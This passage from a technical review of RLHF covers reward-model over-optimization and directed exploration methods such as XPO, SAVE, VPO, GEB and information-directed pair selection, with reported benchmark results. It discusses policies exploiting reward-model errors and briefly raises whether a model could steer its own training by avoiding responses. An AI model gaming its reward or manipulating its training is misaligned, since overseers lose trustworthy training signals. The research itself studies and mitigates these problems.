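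Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and 1,000 prompts per round. A 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced the human judges. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the fine-tuned model. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained. These diminishing returns agree with the prediction, although Gao and colleagues assumed a process that didn't restart each round from the same model.

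The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. By the last round, this gave the reward model four times as much data, which explains part of the gain. But using only the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse with no more data than in the first round, which is good evidence that fresh responses matter. The size of the improvement may not be typical, because Gao and colleagues' reward models needed more than 1,000 comparisons to become useful.

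When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, new labels did not rescue a policy that was already over-optimized, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting avoids this but discards the earlier policy training. Reusing all the comparisons makes reward-model training longer each round, and human judges would also have to provide new labels every round.

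### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues adapt the reward model to the current policy without new labels. They retrain it on the original comparisons, giving each pair the weight

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

In the example of answer length, the straight line would then fit best at the lengths the policy now writes. The KL penalty's reference also moves to the current policy, and the process repeats after every 100,000 training samples. The table gives win rates against reference responses, as judged by a gold model. The pseudo-label method retrains the reward model on the policy's new responses, using artificial labels.

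| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | Pythia 1B, chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 62.9 | 80.5 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| Pseudo-labels | 57.1 | 72.8 | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| Reweighting, three stages | 73.6 | 89.6 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, so even a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times as likely would get a weight of about 1.1. In the runs that tested each change separately, moving the KL reference accounted for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Part of the rest may come from replacing a reward model whose particular errors the policy had learned to exploit. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would test this.

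The method requires the reference model's probability for every response in the comparisons, which rules out many public data sets. It also requires retraining the reward model and PPO's value network at each stage.

### Updating the reward model on its own scores

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that updates the reward model throughout policy training without human labels or an outside judge. SAVE adds a second output to the reward model, which uses only the prompt to predict the average score of the policy's responses. It treats responses that score above this prediction as good and those that score below it as bad, and trains the reward model to separate the two groups further.

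The obvious objection is that the reward model is updated using its own scores, which may be wrong. Suppose the predicted average is 1, a bad response scores 2 and a good one scores 0. If each response had its own separate score, the update would raise the bad response's score and lower the good one's, both by 0.27 times the step size. The policy would then learn from a larger error.

Wang and colleagues designed SAVE to ignore responses whose scores are close to the predicted average, where the labels are least reliable. It also skips a prompt unless some responses score clearly above the average and others clearly below. The table gives the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks in their experiments, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

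| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the initial reward model | 76.0 |
| More training on fixed preference pairs | 76.4 |
| Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses | 76.1 |
| Using the group's mean score instead of the predicted average | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 77.3 |

The two simpler versions support the objection. Wang and colleagues explain that pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses forces their scores apart even when both are equally good, so the reward model learns superficial differences. Using the group mean as the dividing line probably fails for a related reason, since it splits almost every group into good and bad responses. SAVE uses a predicted average instead, so all the responses to a prompt can score above it, in which case SAVE skips the prompt.

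The filter does not remove confident errors. A badly overrated response passes because it is far above the average, and the threshold falls to zero during training. The loss gives some protection by also evening out the scores of responses above the average. If an overrated response scores 4, another scores 2 and the predicted average is 1, the update lowers the first score by 0.34 times the step size and raises the second by 0.39 times the step size. But the loss can't move the overrated response below the average. Only changes to parameters shared with other responses can do that, and they help only if most of the reward model's labels are right.

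The benchmark labels don't come from the reward model, so the gain reflects more than consistency with the model's own judgments. A new policy trained with the improved reward model also had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than one trained with the original, at 54.2 per cent compared with 51.7. But the gains are small, and with a weaker policy, accuracy on one of the preference benchmarks fell from 68.4 to 67.5. SAVE also adds reward-model updates to every training step.

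Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on automatic judges and that human studies would provide stronger evidence. The most direct test would be to have people compare responses from the final policy, then measure how often the original and updated reward models rank those responses the same way people do. Standard benchmarks can miss errors that appear only in the responses this policy has learned to write.

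## Choosing which responses to explore

New human comparisons can correct a reward model, but people can judge only a small share of a policy's responses. In most training methods, the policy samples responses at random and a judge or reward model scores them, which researchers call *passive exploration*. *Directed exploration* instead looks for responses whose quality is still uncertain.

Yang and colleagues list several ways for language models to explore, including temperature sampling, rewards for randomness or novelty, tree search, and training on problems in a chosen order. A higher temperature makes all of a model's writing more varied, including the parts whose quality is already known.

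### The limit of random sampling

Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of one in a million. The chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 samples is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01.$$

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular response, it takes about 693,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing that response at least once. Until the response appears, no reward can reinforce it, although updates on other responses may change its probability. Researchers also ask whether a model could influence its training by avoiding certain responses.

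*Exploratory Preference Optimization* proves that online DPO can fail for this reason even with only two possible responses. If the reference model almost always gives the worse one, nearly every pair contains that response twice, and such a pair provides no training signal. For any small $\beta$, there is a reference model for which, with some fixed probability, every policy in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the best objective value by at least 1/8. That is 259 rounds with $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 with $\beta = 0.01$. A smaller $\beta$ makes the problem worse because the best policy can then rely on responses that are rarer under the reference model.

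This failure is separate from the gap between online and offline training, because here every response comes from the current policy.

### Optimism about untested responses

A standard remedy in reinforcement learning is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, in which the learner acts on the most favourable view of the world that its data allow. It then either earns a high reward or gets evidence against that view.

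Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) applies this to online DPO by adding one term to the loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes the other, $\tilde y_i$. The next policy minimizes

$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma(m),$$

where the second sum is the usual DPO loss and $\alpha$ sets the degree of optimism. The new term lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, which leaves more for everything else.

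The connection with optimism comes from the formula for the best KL-penalized policy, which gives

$$V^*(x) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for every response. A policy that makes the reference model's responses less likely therefore implies a higher best achievable value for the prompt. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, XPO picks one that implies a high value.

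In an earlier example, three responses had true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the reference model generated the third once in a million draws. Two policies had the same DPO loss, although one of them generated the third response 90 per cent of the time. That policy is a failure in offline DPO, but it has the lower XPO loss because it gives the first two responses a tenth of the probability that the best policy does, which lowers the new term by $2.3\alpha$ for each stored response.

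The next round tests the third response. Its implicit reward under the policy is about 16 points higher than those of the other two, but judges prefer the first response to it 73 per cent of the time and are evenly split between it and the second. Each comparison it loses adds about 16 to the DPO loss, so with a modest $\alpha$ the policy soon stops producing it. If the third response had been the best, the same comparisons would have confirmed that.

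XPO samples one response in each pair from the reference model because, if both were sampled from the current policy, the algorithm could fail to explore when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference model covers good responses well.

### What the XPO guarantee assumes

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* proves, under four main assumptions, that the number of comparisons XPO needs does not depend on how well the reference model covers good responses.

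- The model can represent the best KL-penalized policy.
- Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- No policy under consideration changes the log-probability of a response by more than a fixed amount. Without this limit, XPO could keep lowering its new term by moving ever more probability to unseen responses.
- Some single distribution over responses covers all the policies under consideration. The learner does not need to know this distribution.

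The last condition is called *coverability*, and its coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_\mu \max_{\pi,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

With two possible responses, a distribution that gives each one probability 1/2 covers every policy, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, however rarely the reference model gives the better response. For long responses, $C_{\text{cov}}$ can be as large as the number of possible responses, unless the policies have much in common. XPO needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the best objective value.

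The number of comparisons needed also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because when one response is far better than another, almost every comparison favors it and reveals little about the size of the gap. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to remove this exponential dependence.

The guarantee also holds only if training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The new term makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. This problem probably gets worse as $\beta$ shrinks, which is also when directed exploration can help most.

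In a small test, Llama-3-8B models went through three rounds of DPO with and without the new term. XPO scored 29.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for DPO. Changing the random seed can move either score by 3 or 4 points, so these gains may be noise.

### Related methods

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward model to the comparisons and adds a bonus for rewards under which the best policy would have a high value. Adding 10 to every reward would raise this bonus by 10 without changing the policy or the fit to the comparisons. VPO prevents this by requiring rewards to average zero under a fixed *calibration policy*. The bonus then becomes a term that pushes the policy away from the calibration policy. For offline training, VPO reverses the sign of this term, because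 training should be cautious about unfamiliar responses when it cannot collect new comparisons to correct the reward estimates.

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives nearly the same loss as XPO but replaces the reference model with the newest policy after each round. Its method, SELM, ranks each new response together with two existing ones and trains on the best and worst of the three. SELM raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 16.2 points for Zephyr 7B and 11.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These gains are measured against the starting models, so they include whatever ordinary online DPO would have achieved.

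*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that, without adjustments such as VPO's calibration, these bonuses have no effect on the policy under a KL penalty. Under several other penalties, they favour responses that the reference model already gives often, which is the opposite of what their designers intended. The versions of XPO, VPO and SELM used in practice avoid this problem. The paper proposes GEB, a family of bonuses that includes all three and also works with the other penalties.

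They compared the methods over three rounds of training with a KL penalty. The figures are percentage win rates against the starting model.

| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

None of the three older methods clearly beat plain DPO on both models. GEB did, but by less than 3 points. It also hardly changed the variety of the responses. With DPO, 84.2 per cent of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 84.2 to 84.5 per cent with GEB. On ordinary chat prompts, where the starting model already writes good answers fairly often, a bonus for exploration seems to add little.

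### Asking about the most informative pair

Directed exploration can also choose which of the policy's responses a judge compares, without changing how the policy samples them. A pair is worth comparing if plausible reward models predict different winners. Suppose four reward models predict the chance that the first response in each pair wins.

| Pair | Predictions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
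| Two equally good answers | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A familiar good answer and a bad one | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two answers of disputed quality | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The outcome is equally hard to predict for the first and third pairs, but only the third comparison would show which reward models are wrong.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), describes a training method built around this variance. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 200,000 training prompts and a simulated judge, which was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of responses, the judge computed a Bradley-Terry probability and chose between them at random according to that probability.

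The reward model has one main output and an ensemble of 100 small networks, all built on the same language model. Each member of the ensemble combines a network trained on the comparisons with one that keeps its random starting values. The fixed random networks make the members' predictions differ wherever training on the comparisons has not yet made them similar. The ensemble adds less than 5 per cent to the number of parameters, so it takes far less computation than 100 separate reward models.

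For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The judge is shown the pair with the highest variance across the ensemble. For a prompt about whether a comment on water-rich foods was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

After every 64 choices, the method updates both the reward model and the policy. The policy update is a form of REINFORCE. If the reward model gives $y$ a probability $p$ of beating $y'$, the signal for $y$ is

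$$p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an *affirmative nudge*. Each pair counts in both orders. With $p = 0.8$ and no nudge, the two signals are +0.3 and −0.3. With a nudge of 0.05, they would be +0.35 and −0.25. A KL penalty ties the policy to a moving average of its own past parameters instead of a fixed reference model.

Without the nudge, performance collapsed after a number of batches. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate gave worse final results than adding the nudge. Asghari and colleagues do not derive the effect, but their sampler may explain it. The sampler keeps only the five most probable tokens at each step, so a constant positive signal makes the discarded tokens less likely. This may stop probability from drifting to text that the reward model never scores. If samples came from the policy's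 full distribution, adding a constant to every signal would leave the average update unchanged.

### Measured and projected gains

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods, which they tuned separately.

| Method | Who writes the compared responses | When the policy and reward model change | How the judged pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the choices | At random |
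| Periodic | Latest policy | Retrained from the start every 25,600 choices | At random |
| Online | Current policy | Every 64 choices | At random |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Every 64 choices | Highest variance |

The score was the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated judge would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed method scored as well as offline training did with 200,000.

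That figure includes the benefits of fresh responses, frequent updates and the nudge as well as the choice of pairs. Comparing the last two rows of the table isolates the effect of directed exploration more closely. The information-directed method did better there too, but Asghari and colleagues give a multiple only for the comparison with offline training. The information-directed method's reward model also had a larger main output network than the others, although giving the other methods a similar one did not help them. In another test, online training without a separate reward model did somewhat better than offline training but fell well short of the full online method.

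The widely quoted thousandfold gain is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of the offline and information-directed methods, where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each method. Extending the curves suggests that the information-directed method would do as well with one million choices as offline training with one billion. The offline curve would have to hold for 5,000 times as much data as anyone collected in the experiment.

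The result is also sensitive to the fit. A gain of ten at 20,000 choices and a thousand at one million implies that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training. If that ratio were 1.8, the gain at one million would be about 230.

The measured gain depends on a simulated judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, without fatigue or changes in standards. The same judge supplied the training choices and the final scores, so the experiment does not show whether people would prefer the results by the same margin.

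### What the starting model makes reachable

Choosing among 16 samples helps only if one of them is the response worth finding. A response with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled each time would appear in about one of every 62,500 sets of 16.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs of exploration: the number of responses that a judge scores and the number that the model has to generate. They measure how well the starting model covers the best policy by

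$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the best policy gives a response half the time and the starting model gives it once in a million draws, $C$ is at least 500,000. Good exploration can keep the number of judgements far below $C$. But Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an algorithm must generate at least about

$$\min\left\{C,\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\right\}$$

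responses, unless it has a judge score a substantial fraction of all possible responses. This form of the bound applies to rewards with a range of 1 and models with enough adjustable features.

In the proof, only one of many responses is good, and the learner doesn't know which. The learner can search through settings of the model's parameters until it finds one that makes the good response likely, but this takes time that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Otherwise, it has to sample from the starting model until it gets that response.

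| Method | Responses judged | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Grows with $C$ in the worst case | Same as the number judged |
| XPO | Does not depend on $C$ | Two per round for judging, plus any needed to minimize its loss, for which no efficient method is known |
| SpannerSampling | Does not depend on $C$ | Grows with $C$ |

SpannerSampling, Foster and colleagues' algorithm, first draws many pairs from the starting model and requests scores only for pairs whose features differ enough from those it has already collected. It then estimates the rewards and reweights the starting model's samples accordingly, ignoring reward estimates for features that the first stage did not cover. Even after training, producing one answer can take about $C$ samples from the starting model. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm that explores only with ordinary trained policies, as XPO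 does, can guarantee both few judgements and a practical running time.

Exploring token by token can reduce the number of attempts needed to find a good response. Suppose a good response has 20 tokens and the starting model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. The whole response has a probability of about one in a million, but a learner that can return to a promising prefix and try again needs only a few attempts at each token. The learner must be able to tell which prefixes are promising, and the proof assumes that their values are weighted sums of known features.

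All these results concern a simplified model, equivalent to training only the last layer of a network. The lower bound also uses a single prompt. A real model trains on many prompts, and the theorem does not rule out that solving easier problems makes the answers to harder ones more likely before the model has ever sampled them.

The closest thing to contrary evidence is an experiment on difficult mathematics by Li and colleagues. They took a set of 17,000 problems, removed about 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, and trained the model on the rest. The figures are the percentage of test problems with at least one correct answer out of 16.

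| Training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8 | 57.8 | 23.2 | 56.9 |
| GEB, three versions | 92.8 to 93.0 | 64.6 to 65.8 | 28.2 to 29.5 | 61.9 to 62.8 |

The gain of about 5 points is larger than on chat prompts, which supports the idea that directed exploration matters most when good answers are rare. It does not show that exploration can overcome poor coverage, because a problem the model solves one time in five would still pass the two-attempt filter 64 per cent of the time, and every training pair had to include a correct answer. A stricter test would train only on problems that the starting model fails to solve in 10,000 attempts, then check whether directed exploration solves more of them than random sampling with the same number of generated responses.
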